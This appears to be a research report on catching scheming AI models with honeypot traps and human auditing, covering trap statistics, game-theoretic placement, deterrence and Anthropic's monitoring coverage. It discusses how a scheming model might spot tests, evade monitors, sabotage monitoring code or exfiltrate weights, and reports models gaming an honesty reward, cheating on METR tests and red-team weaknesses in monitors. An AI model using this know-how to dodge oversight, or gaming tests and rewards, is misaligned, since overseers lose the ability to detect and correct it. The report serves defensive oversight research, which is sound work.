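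Even if the result holds up in longer attacks, it would be a mistake to apply it to scheming. Horizon3's models were told to look for targets, and a wrong mark couldn't get them shut down. A schemer chooses for itself whether to act and has a lot to lose if caught. The study is more relevant to overeager agents, which may also continue an assigned task after noticing a good reason to stop.

### A less dramatic trap

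If a schemer avoids anything it recognises as a test, a modest opportunity in routine work may be more informative than a staged escape. The invented figures below compare the two, assuming a 10% chance, before any test results, that the model is a schemer, and that a schemer never takes an opportunity it suspects is a test.

| | Staged escape | Routine task |
|---|---|---|
| Schemers that suspect a test | 80% | 10% |
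| Unsuspecting schemers that take the bait | 60% | 30% |
| All schemers that take the bait | 12% | 27% |
| Other models that take the bait | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of scheming after a hit | 40% | 97% |
| Chance of scheming after a pass | 9.1% | 7.5% |

A schemer that suspects nothing is twice as likely to take the staged escape as to misbehave on the routine task, but so many schemers suspect the escape that the routine task catches more of them. Hits on the routine task are also much more convincing, because ordinary models have less reason to treat the situation as a story and play along. If fewer than 55% of schemers suspected the escape, it would catch more of them, but its hits would still be easier to explain innocently.

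Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it is very hard to get models to do anything surprising or concerning without some drama or other unnatural element in the scenario. Its best examples started from bad behaviour people had reported in real use, and even then most cases had a plausible innocent explanation, such as unclear instructions. Developers should therefore expect routine traps to produce very few hits, and they will need good checks with prompted model organisms to show that the traps can catch anything.

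A routine trap might also test the wrong thing, because a model could cut a small corner in its daily work and still refuse to steal its own weights, or behave well every day while it waits for a real chance to escape. The developer can reduce this problem by staging the ordinary first step of a grave threat. For example, an agent that manages computing jobs could get a chance on a normal day to launch one outside the monitoring system, but would almost never find an open route for sending its weights outside the company.

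Monitoring code is another good place for such traps, at least in a company whose agents already work on it. Sabotaging that code could do serious damage, but working on it is routine for those agents, and the tasks in Google DeepMind's honeypots rarely made models suspect a test.

A few staged escapes are still worth running, because some models misbehave even when they suspect a test, and a clear attempt at exfiltration would be important to know about. But a pass is weak evidence of good behaviour, and a second or third version of the same escape is probably a poor use of expert time if models recognise it as easily as the first.

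Before building many versions of a trap, the developer can show a model some transcripts from it alongside real transcripts of similar work and ask which are tests. If the model can't tell, the trap is probably convincing enough to use. If it can, the developer should repeat the comparison using a version of the task without the bait. If the model recognises that version too, the environment probably needs work. If it recognises only the version with the bait, the developer should consider a different opportunity. The developer shouldn't just keep rewriting the trap until the model stops mentioning tests, because the model might still suspect a test without saying so.

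## How many traps to build and how often to run them

Most honeypot tests of current models find no confirmed misconduct, so a developer planning one needs to know how much a clean result would show. That depends on the number of runs and how much they differ from one another.

### What zero hits prove

Suppose a model takes the bait with probability p in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it never takes the bait in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. When a model never takes the bait, statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. A higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

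UK AISI found no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage in its 297 scenarios. If we count each scenario as one independent run, the 95% upper bound on each model's sabotage rate is 3/297, or about 1%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a better estimate of the rate than zero. It assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible before the test, so after n runs without sabotage, the chance of sabotage on the next run is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.3% here.

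A bound of 1% is weak for a heavily used model. With 100,000 similar opportunities a year, a model could commit sabotage 1,000 times and still be within the bound. A model that took one opportunity in 1,000 would pass all 297 scenarios 74% of the time. Testers would need 3,000 runs without sabotage to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every hit. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2%. Souly and colleagues had trouble tuning their automatic grader because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage. When people review the runs it flags, they find its false alarms but not the sabotage it missed. Running the grader on prompted model organisms gives a rough idea of how much it misses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues have worked out how to correct for an imperfect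 AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

The bound's most important limit is that it covers only situations like those tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, but trap designers rarely sample at random. UK AISI's scenarios all involve AI research, so 297 clean runs are little evidence of whether a model would steal its own weights.

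### New scenarios and repeated runs

The 297 runs aren't fully independent. UK AISI creates its scenarios by varying a few factors, so two scenarios may differ only in the research method. A model that behaves well in one will probably behave well in the other, so the second run adds less information than the first. Repeating the same scenario usually adds even less.

Miller splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. One part comes from which scenarios the testers happened to choose, and the other from randomness in what the model does when it faces the same scenario again. For n scenarios run m times each, the variance of the average is

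variance = (B + W/m) / n

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance within them. Extra repeats shrink only W/m, a point that *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also makes about agents. The share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, B/(B + W), is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates it for repeated runs of agents. Putting ρ into Miller's formula gives the number of independent runs that would be equally precise:

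effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 300 runs, with illustrative values of ρ.

| How the 300 runs are divided | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 30 runs each | 77 | 19 | 11 |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 158 | 55 | 33 |
| 100 scenarios, 3 runs each | 250 | 150 | 107 |
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With ρ at 0.5, 30 scenarios run ten times each count as about 55 independent runs. However often the developer repeats them, they never count as more than n/ρ, or 60. If all 300 runs were clean, the upper bound on the misconduct rate would be roughly 5%, compared with 1% for 300 different scenarios. The 5% figure is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, and a test with no hits is an extreme case.

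Ignoring this kind of correlation can cause large errors. When Miller analysed Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test gave only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would have. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing reported in 2026 that typical evaluation pipelines understate their standard errors by 40–60%.

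A developer could easily mistake this noise for progress. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. To find out whether new training has reduced misconduct, the developer should run the old and new models on the same traps and compare the results trap by trap. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

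The developer can't estimate ρ from a series without hits, because every run has the same result. They can get a rough value from runs with prompted model organisms, though an organism strongly instructed to misbehave may be more consistent than a real schemer.

Repeats can still be worth buying, because a new scenario takes expert time and another run mostly takes computing power. The most efficient number of repeats is about

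m = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If building a scenario costs 100 times as much as running it once and ρ is 0.5, it is best to run each scenario ten times. With a budget equal to the cost of 3,300 runs, you could build 30 scenarios and run each ten times, which is as informative as 55 independent runs, or build about 33 and run each once, which is as informative as 33. If building a scenario costs no more than running it once, as it might with automatic generation, it is best to run each scenario once.

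Repeats also help when a model misbehaves only occasionally in a particular scenario. In the budget spreadsheet scenario, for example, Gemini committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, according to *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*. At that rate, a single run would miss the sabotage 94% of the time, while 50 runs would have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the model rarely misbehaves even in its worst scenario, ρ is low and repeats are nearly as useful as new scenarios.

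Testers shouldn't make the model less random to reduce the number of repeats. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because this can change the average result as well as its spread. Testing only the model's most predictable answer can also miss harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewordings of a request could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to vary the scenarios too.

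### Rates too low to observe

Even thousands of runs can't directly measure a rate of one in a million, but researchers can extrapolate from the situations where misconduct is most likely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

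Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They also made forecasts more relevant to honeypots, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself and moving its weights elsewhere. When no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts for the worst instructions in the large set were off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for a simpler statistical method.

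This is promising, but it's hard to apply to a trap in which an agent works for hours. Researchers can read the probability of a multiple-choice answer directly from the model, but an agent's decision to steal a password may depend on hundreds of earlier steps. The tester would have to repeat the whole task many times, and if no trap ever produced misconduct, there would be no trend to extrapolate. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as real use, and a patient schemer would try to violate that assumption.

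The forecasts may be more useful for deciding how to generate traps. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing queries that provoke bad behaviour. Using the forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

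Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In general, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have needed by simply repeating the test.

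The altered model has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces the original's kind of misconduct, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns. This could easily happen with sabotage, because a model pushed towards bad behaviour might write crude malicious code where a real schemer would introduce a subtle bug. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". For now, developers should probably use these methods to study traps that already produce occasional hits, and not as a substitute for building more traps.

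### A rule for choosing the next trap

Choosing which trap to build next resembles a problem in search theory. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a target hidden in one of several boxes, where a searcher can open the right box and still miss the target. To find the target fastest on average, the searcher always opens the box with the highest chance of success per unit of time. Each failed look lowers that box's chance, so the searcher eventually moves on to another.

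For traps, the corresponding rule is to build next the one with the highest priority:

priority = w × q × (1 − q)ᵏ / c

Here w is the weight of the threat, taken from the developer's ranking by expected harm; q is the chance that one trap of this kind catches a misaligned model, given the planned number of runs; k is the number of such traps already built; and c is the cost of another. The formula includes (1 − q)ᵏ, the chance that all the existing traps would miss the model, because a new trap adds something only if they do.

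The next table works through an invented example with a budget of 12.

| Threat | w | q | c | Priority of first trap | Traps built | Priority of next trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with monitoring | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.600 | 5 | 0.197 |
| Sabotage of safety research | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.250 | 3 | 0.182 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Weight exfiltration | 4 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

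The developer starts with four monitoring traps, whose priorities fall from 0.600 to 0.307. A research sabotage trap then has a slightly higher priority (0.250) than a fifth monitoring trap (0.246). The developer builds both, then adds two more sabotage traps and finally one for privilege escalation, which uses up the budget. Monitoring gets the most traps even though research sabotage has a higher weight, because a monitoring trap uses half as much of the budget and is twice as likely to work.

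Exfiltration gets no traps, even though it has the second-highest weight. This result depends heavily on q, which is a guess. If the chance that an exfiltration trap works were just over 0.1 instead of the assumed 0.05, an exfiltration trap would replace the third sabotage trap under the rule. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

In this example, giving every threat at least one trap reduces overall detection only slightly. The developer would build five monitoring traps, two for sabotage, and one each for escalation and exfiltration, again for 12. The sum of each threat's weight times its chance of detection falls about 6%, from 3.57 to 3.37. That loss seems worth accepting for protection against a bad guess.

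The rule also assumes that traps of the same kind succeed or fail independently. In the worst case, a q of 0.2 means that 20% of misaligned models would take every monitoring trap and the other 80% would take none. The first trap would then catch every model that five could catch, and the developer would have wasted four units of the budget. The outcomes are probably partly correlated, which is another reason to spread traps across threats and to make those for the same threat as different as possible.

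Search theory gives another reason for some coverage of every threat. In Lidbetter's game, the hider chooses a box in response to how the searcher behaves, so a box the searcher never opened would be the perfect hiding place.

A single exfiltration trap with a q of 0.05 would still miss 19 out of 20 misaligned models, but after building it, the developer can test it on prompted model organisms and replace the guessed q with a better estimate.

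### Costs that limit the number

The cost in the rule should include much more than writing the first version of a trap. Automated tools such as *AutoHoney* can cut the engineering work, but traps from the same template tend to share the same flaws. A developer with 300 variations on three basic ideas may have much less coverage than one would expect from 300 traps, so some of the time saved should go into new ideas. Traps in a working codebase also need maintenance, because changes to the code can break the task or make the bait look out of place.

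Staff spend more time reviewing flags as the number of runs grows. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of runs and a person needs half an hour to clear each flag. Reviewing a test with 300 runs would take three hours, and reviewing one with 30,000 runs would take 300 hours. Souly and colleagues counted a run as flagged if any of its branches looked like sabotage, so every retry by the simulator gave the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. The time counted for each repeated run should therefore include its share of this review, which lowers the best number of repeats.

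A trap can also stop working if descriptions or transcripts of it get into a later model's training data, because that model may recognise the trap and avoid it. Computer security has a similar problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, notes that attackers can already use scripts to identify common honeypots. One leaked trap could expose every other trap built from the same template. Developers can keep a few traps unpublished and save them for important decisions, but they then have to pay for traps they rarely run.

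A more immediate danger is that a fake weakness turns out to be a real one. An engineer might plant a login that works somewhere nobody checked, or forget to remove a deliberate flaw after the test. Another agent or an outside attacker could then use it. Conventional honeypots are generally isolated from the systems a company depends on, as *SoK* explains, but a trap in live work can't be fully isolated. Google DeepMind's honeypots avoid much of this risk because they contain no planted weaknesses and run in simulated environments. Even in ordinary computer security, operators still hesitate to put traps in their software despite the proven benefits, according to *Koney* (Kahlhofer, Golinelli and Rass, 2025).

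The hardest downside to estimate is how much repeated deception weakens a model's trust in its developer. A developer may want a model to believe it when it warns that a system is real, or to report a problem because the model expects somebody to act on it. A model that has learned from transcripts or public reports that its developer often stages emergencies has less reason to do either. The developer could tell models that some of the situations they meet will be tests. That would make the deception easier to defend, but it would also give a scheming model one more reason to suspect every opportunity.

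## Placing traps when the model expects them

The priority rule for choosing the next trap treats a misaligned model like an object that stays in one place while the developer searches for it. A scheming model might guess where the traps are and misbehave somewhere else. Computer security researchers study a similar problem as a game between a defender with a limited number of honeypots and an attacker who expects them.

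### Choosing at random

In these games, a pure strategy is a definite choice, such as putting the only honeypot next to the payroll server. A mixed strategy gives each choice a probability and picks one at random. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), an overview of the field, recommends modelling longer contests as Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and makes the best reply. The defender moves first, so the attacker may know how often the defender protects each site, but not where the honeypot is today. Airports have used such models to randomise security checkpoints (Park and Dagher, 2025, *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*).

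An example with invented values shows why randomness helps. Two sites are worth 10 and 4 to an attacker, who gets nothing from a site with a trap, and the defender has one trap. If the defender always traps the richer site, the attacker goes to the other and gains 4. If the defender traps the richer site with probability p and the poorer one the rest of the time, the attacker can expect 10(1 − p) from the richer site and 4p from the poorer. The defender does best by making these equal:

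10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14, or about 71%

The attacker then gains about 2.9 on average from either site. Knowing that the richer site is trapped 71% of the time doesn't help without knowing where the trap is on a particular day. The defender has to choose the site at random, because if the richer site were trapped on the same five days every week, also 71% of the time, the attacker would soon learn to come on the other two.

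Random placement need not cover every site. A third site worth 1 would get no trap, since the attacker already expects 2.9 from each of the others. A developer should therefore give some chance of a trap to every threat that would tempt a model if left unguarded, and may leave out the minor ones.

### Placement with a limited budget

In more realistic models, the best defence also tends to randomise among a few good placements. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies military networks whose machines lose contact as they move. The defender puts a limited number of honeypots on the links between machines, and the attacker picks a route to a valuable target. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a network of 20 machines, the best defence at one stage of the game randomised among only three of the ten possible placements.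 The attacker gained less against this approach than against random placement or a strategy that ignored future changes to the network.

That model assumes the defender knows what the attacker values. Park and Dagher instead consider several types of attacker with different targets and skills. Their defender assigns a probability to each type, updates it after each round, and moves the honeypots to maximise the value protected minus the cost. The attackers are fully rational and know the network, but not where the honeypots are. In simulations, the method generally did better than placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines. But with only one honeypot, it sometimes did worse than both, because the defender began with no idea which type of attacker was likely. A developer that can plant only one or two traps may likewise gain little from elaborate calculations about what kind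 of misaligned model it faces.

Good placement is also useless if the attacker can recognise the honeypots. In *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks*, Zaman, Tao and colleagues (2024) asked which spare network addresses should hold honeypots when the rest of the network consists of working machines. Their attacker has a few new attack methods that ordinary defences don't detect, and loses one each time it attacks a honeypot, because the defender then learns the method. The defender aims to minimise the expected value of the real machines that the attacker compromises.

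This is an optimisation against a fixed attacker rather than a full game, because the attacker's order of preference is an input. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known fast method solves every large case exactly. Zaman and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best answer as the defender likes, though closer answers take more computing time.

In simulations with 255 working machines, losses rose only slightly as the attacker got better at telling honeypots from real machines, then rose sharply once its skill passed a threshold. If traps for AI models behave similarly, a small improvement in a new model's ability to recognise tests could ruin a whole collection of traps at once. However, the simulated attacker didn't learn from its earlier attacks, and the defender never moved the honeypots.

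Zaman and colleagues also found that losses to cautious attackers varied more than losses to bold ones. Cautious attackers reacted strongly to small differences in how suspicious each machine looked, so their choices were harder to predict. A patient scheming model would presumably be cautious too, which is a reason not to rely on a single forecast of where it would act.

### Deterrence and detection

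The attacker in Sayed and colleagues' 2023 paper has no option to stop attacking. A scheming model does, which matters a great deal to a developer that wants to know what the model would do. Traps can detect misconduct by catching a model that acts on a fake opportunity, or deter it by making the model expect to be caught. A model that abstains because it expects traps does no harm, but it also gives no evidence about its goals.

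The difference appears in the two-site example if getting caught carries a penalty of 10 and the model has the option of choosing neither site. The model knows how often the developer traps each site.

| How often the developer traps the richer site | The model's best choice | Chance of a catch | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Poorer site | 0% | 4 |
| 80% | Poorer site | 20% | 3.2 |
| 60% | Neither | 0% | 0 |
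| 40% | Richer site | 40% | 6 |

At 60%, neither site is worth trying, so the model stays away and looks the same as a model with no wish to misbehave. At 40%, the developer has a good chance of exposing a bad model, but a model that isn't caught gets the larger prize. One trap can deter attempts at both sites only if the penalty for being caught is more than about 6.3, the square root of 10 × 4. With a smaller penalty, at least one site is always worth trying.

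Whether the developer should prefer to deter misconduct or catch it depends on the setting. In a sealed test before release, every opportunity is fake, so deterrence prevents no harm and only hides evidence that the model would misbehave. In live work, most opportunities are real, so deterring misconduct may be more valuable than catching it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, worked out the best share of honeypots for a defender who wants both to protect real machines and to gain information from attacks on honeypots. In their model, the attacker knows what share of machines are honeypots but sees only whether each machine looks busy or quiet. The attacker attacks less often as the share of honeypots rises, and the best share is always at one of two thresholds where the attacker's behaviour changes.

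In one of their examples, half of the real machines look busy. The best share of honeypots is about 28%, and the attacker then attacks 80% of the busy machines and none of the quiet ones. When 85% of real machines look busy, the best share drops to just under 19%, and the attacker attacks every machine, including the honeypots. Extra honeypots would protect fewer real machines in that network, so the defender does better to allow the attacks and learn from them. The percentages depend on invented payoffs, but they show that the best number of honeypots can be too low to deter the attacker.

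### What more tests achieve

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. In its example, a company runs a coding model on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never misbehaves. A misaligned model's goal is to plant security flaws in real code, and it gains nothing from behaving well after release. It can't tell tests from real use or remember earlier runs, so it has to choose one rate of misconduct for every run.

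If that rate were fixed at 1%, the model would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. A strategic model instead chooses the rate that maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the harm it can do afterwards. That rate is 1 in 1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it plants about ten flaws on average.

By the same formula, the model would halve its rate of misconduct if it faced 2,000 tests. It would still pass all of them about 37% of the time, but would plant only about five flaws after release. The extra tests would therefore deter misconduct without making the company more likely to catch the model. They would improve detection only if the model's rate of misconduct were fixed. If the model also gained just over a thousandth as much from behaving well after release as from planting a flaw, its best rate would be zero. It would then pass every test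 and never plant a flaw, and the company would learn nothing about its goals.

This reassuring result fails if the model sometimes sees proof that a task is real. If it expects such proof after release, it can behave perfectly until then, and extra tests will never catch it. Conversely, if tests often contain obvious giveaways, a model that sees none will infer that it is probably in real use, and may misbehave in a convincing test. A developer might therefore catch more misconduct with its best traps by mixing in some clumsy ones, although nobody seems to have tried this with a real model.

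Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that can do harm in a way the evaluator can't recognise. Such a model would never just comply, because it risks nothing by doing undetectable harm. Traps that deter obvious sabotage could therefore push a scheming model towards diffuse underperformance, and opportunities for that are much harder to fake.

### When to disclose the traps

In the first version of the two-site example, the defender could publish the 71% without losing anything. Park and Dagher cite a proof by Yin and colleagues that, in a broad class of security games, the best strategy to commit to openly is also a best strategy when the attacker can't observe it. The defender has to keep the location of each trap secret but can often reveal the general policy.

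Disclosure makes more difference when the model can abstain. Suppose the developer traps the richer site 60% of the time. If the model doesn't know that traps exist, it goes for the richer site, and the developer either catches it or suffers a harm of 10. If the model knows about the policy and believes it, it abstains. Disclosure therefore suits live work, where the developer mainly wants to prevent harm, and secrecy suits tests before release, where the developer mainly wants evidence.

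Complete secrecy is unrealistic, because companies publish reports about their honeypots and later models can learn from them. But a developer can still control what it tells a model about the task at hand. The instructions used after release could include a notice that some opportunities to break rules are tests, and the developer could leave that notice out of most pre-release tests. It could then compare how the model behaves in the same traps with and without the notice. A model that breaks the rules only when the notice is missing may be responding to the risk of being caught, though the notice could also have reminded it of the rules.

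The developer could also bluff by claiming to run many more traps than it does. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes earlier work in which a leader announces one strategy and plays another. Bluffing would be an easy way to deter misconduct, but it would add to the deception that already threatens a model's trust in its developer. An honest notice with no numbers is probably better, though it may do little to restrain overeager agents, since some models misbehave even when they suspect a test.

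### How far the analogy holds

An AI developer has two advantages over a network defender. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so the developer learns something about all of them by catching one, while a defender who catches one intruder learns little about the next. The developer can also run the same situation many times, and could even take a promising opportunity from the records of real work and replay it in a sealed copy of the original environment. If the model sees exactly what it saw the first time, nothing it sees can reveal the test.

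These advantages make misconduct riskier for a schemer, so they should help deter it as well as detect it. A cautious model that understood them might wait for a better opportunity than an intruder would.

The games are also a poor guide to exact numbers because of other differences. Network attackers can learn from experience how common honeypots are. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the players' behaviour took about 10,000 rounds to stabilise. A model without memory between runs can't learn this way, so its expectations come mostly from training and its instructions, and may be badly wrong. The developer also doesn't know what a scheming model would value or how much it would mind getting caught. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises several earlier honeypot games for leaving out the players' uncertainty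 about their own payoffs, and that uncertainty is surely greater when testing AI systems.

Today's models may not make these calculations well either. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, asked language models to place honeypots in small networks after a machine had left. Without special training, every model, including the four commercial ones, did worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the options. Openly available models of modest size did much better after training on solved examples. The models were playing the defender, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would behave as attackers. A schemer also doesn't need an exact solution to decide that a tempting password looks too risky.

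A model can also come to avoid traps without calculating anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers checked how fast digital organisms copied themselves and tried to weed out the fast ones. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the checks and quickly otherwise. Training a model on its results in honeypot tests could have the same effect, so developers should keep those results out of training.

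Choosing traps partly at random has little downside and doesn't require the model to be a good strategist. Relying on deterrence is riskier, because it works only if the model expects traps, dislikes getting caught and acts on both. A developer should therefore treat any deterrent effect as a bonus and not use it to justify weaker safeguards on real opportunities.

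## What human auditing of real actions finds and costs

Auditors examine work the model has already done, so developers don't have to make a fake opportunity look real or guess which kind would lead the model to misbehave. But people can read only a tiny part of what a heavily used model produces, so developers use automated monitors to scan much more of it and flag suspicious cases for people to check.

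### From log to response

Auditing starts with a log of the model's instructions, its actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads some or all of the log and flags possible misconduct. A second filter removes common false alarms, and people review some of the remaining cases. If they confirm misconduct, the developer can undo the damage, search for similar actions, and change the model's permissions or training.

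Anthropic's monitors look for deception, serious departures from what the user wanted, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security, attempts to make agents harder to observe, and anything else that contributes to the company's eight threat pathways. thezvi would add a category for behaviour the monitor can't explain, because odd behaviour is worth checking even when nobody can say what is wrong with it.

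Good logs also make it possible to review past activity after a safeguard fails. When Anthropic discovered that its vendors' staff had used Claude for eleven months without biology filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it still held. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the search flagged 62 transcripts that weren't part of deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It couldn't do a similar review for the unmonitored sub-agent that deleted computing jobs.

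When reviewers find strange behaviour, Anthropic's staff discuss how much effort to spend on it and decide. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible use of time, but the first slip by a patient, scheming model might look like one of those failures. Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant cases, but not to catch subtle ones reliably.

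### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic uses two main monitors on its internal work. One reads only the model's responses, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the prompts. The table gives the shares from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which are close to those from April. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the model takes ten harmful actions and that the monitor samples each one independently.

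| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share it reads | Chance of reading at least one of ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning, from common agent software | Responses only | All | 100% |
| Responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Responses only | 5% | 40% |
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | Prompts and responses | 25% | 94% |
| Other automated use with signs of tool use | Prompts and responses | 0.2% | 2% |
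| Everything else | Prompts and responses | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

The calculation is probably too pessimistic for long tasks. A prompt from late in a task contains the earlier steps, so one sampled exchange can cover many actions. The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, but gave no new percentages.

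In April, the first monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read and the second flagged 1%. The second monitor's rate had been 0.3% until Anthropic let it reason before giving a verdict. That change also made it better at catching misconduct, raising the share it flagged from 70% to 93% in 69 test runs where Mythos Preview had completed a side task that the monitor was supposed to notice.

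A second stage then discards about 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarises the rest. People review about 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) a week across both monitors.

The monitoring section of Anthropic's April update omits several figures that would help other developers plan audits: the total traffic, the number of cases reviewers confirmed, the time they spend on each case, and the usual delay between an action and its review. Without the total traffic, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the agents' work those 50 trajectories represent.

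### METR's reviews

METR examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026, when monitoring covered 10% of internal Claude Code use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends raising coverage to nearly 100%. It also recommends attacking the review processes to test them, using several different models for important reviews, and having people check the AI reviewers' judgments. If a single model does all the reviewing, every review can miss the same problems.

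METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It considered the artificial tests weaker evidence because the model might have recognised them as tests. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR reports that the only change was a rewording of one minor point.

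A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then realised it meant Anthropic had known about worse weaknesses. The monitor almost always missed the tester's best strategy, so its high catch rates on standard tests may not apply to a model that knows the monitor's weaknesses.

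### Misconduct that nobody staged

The strongest argument for audits is that they cover real work with real consequences. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review before letting agents based on Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. These behaviours tended to involve long tasks with network access, which are hard to test in a day. Testers can build a trap that imitates such a task, but only if they have thought of the task first.

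Reading transcripts can also reveal misconduct that nobody would have known to stage. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned the habit from tasks that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. These transcripts came from training rather than real work, but the same kind of reading works on both. Monitoring of internal use also found several cases of dishonesty that Anthropic hadn't detected in any other way.

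METR also found cheating in tests it had designed to measure how long a task Claude models could complete. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though the comparison is rough because METR used different software for the two models and checked for cheating differently. METR learned about the cheating only because it looked at how the models got their results.

Audits can also connect actions that look harmless separately. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It says this approach has helped it catch several attempts to use a customer's stolen account against that customer. The same approach could help detect diffuse harm. A reviewer learns almost nothing from one weak experiment, but a developer that compares hundreds might find that the agent makes more mistakes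 when the result would lead to tighter control. METR recommends tracking how often possible warning signs appear over time, which a weekly reading of the worst cases can't do.

### False alarms and lost cases

Misconduct is rare enough that most flags are false alarms, even with a good monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents produce a million exchanges in a week and ten contain misconduct. The monitor catches nine of the ten but flags 10,000 exchanges in total, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. Nobody can review 10,000 exchanges carefully in a week, and a reviewer who sees a thousand false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

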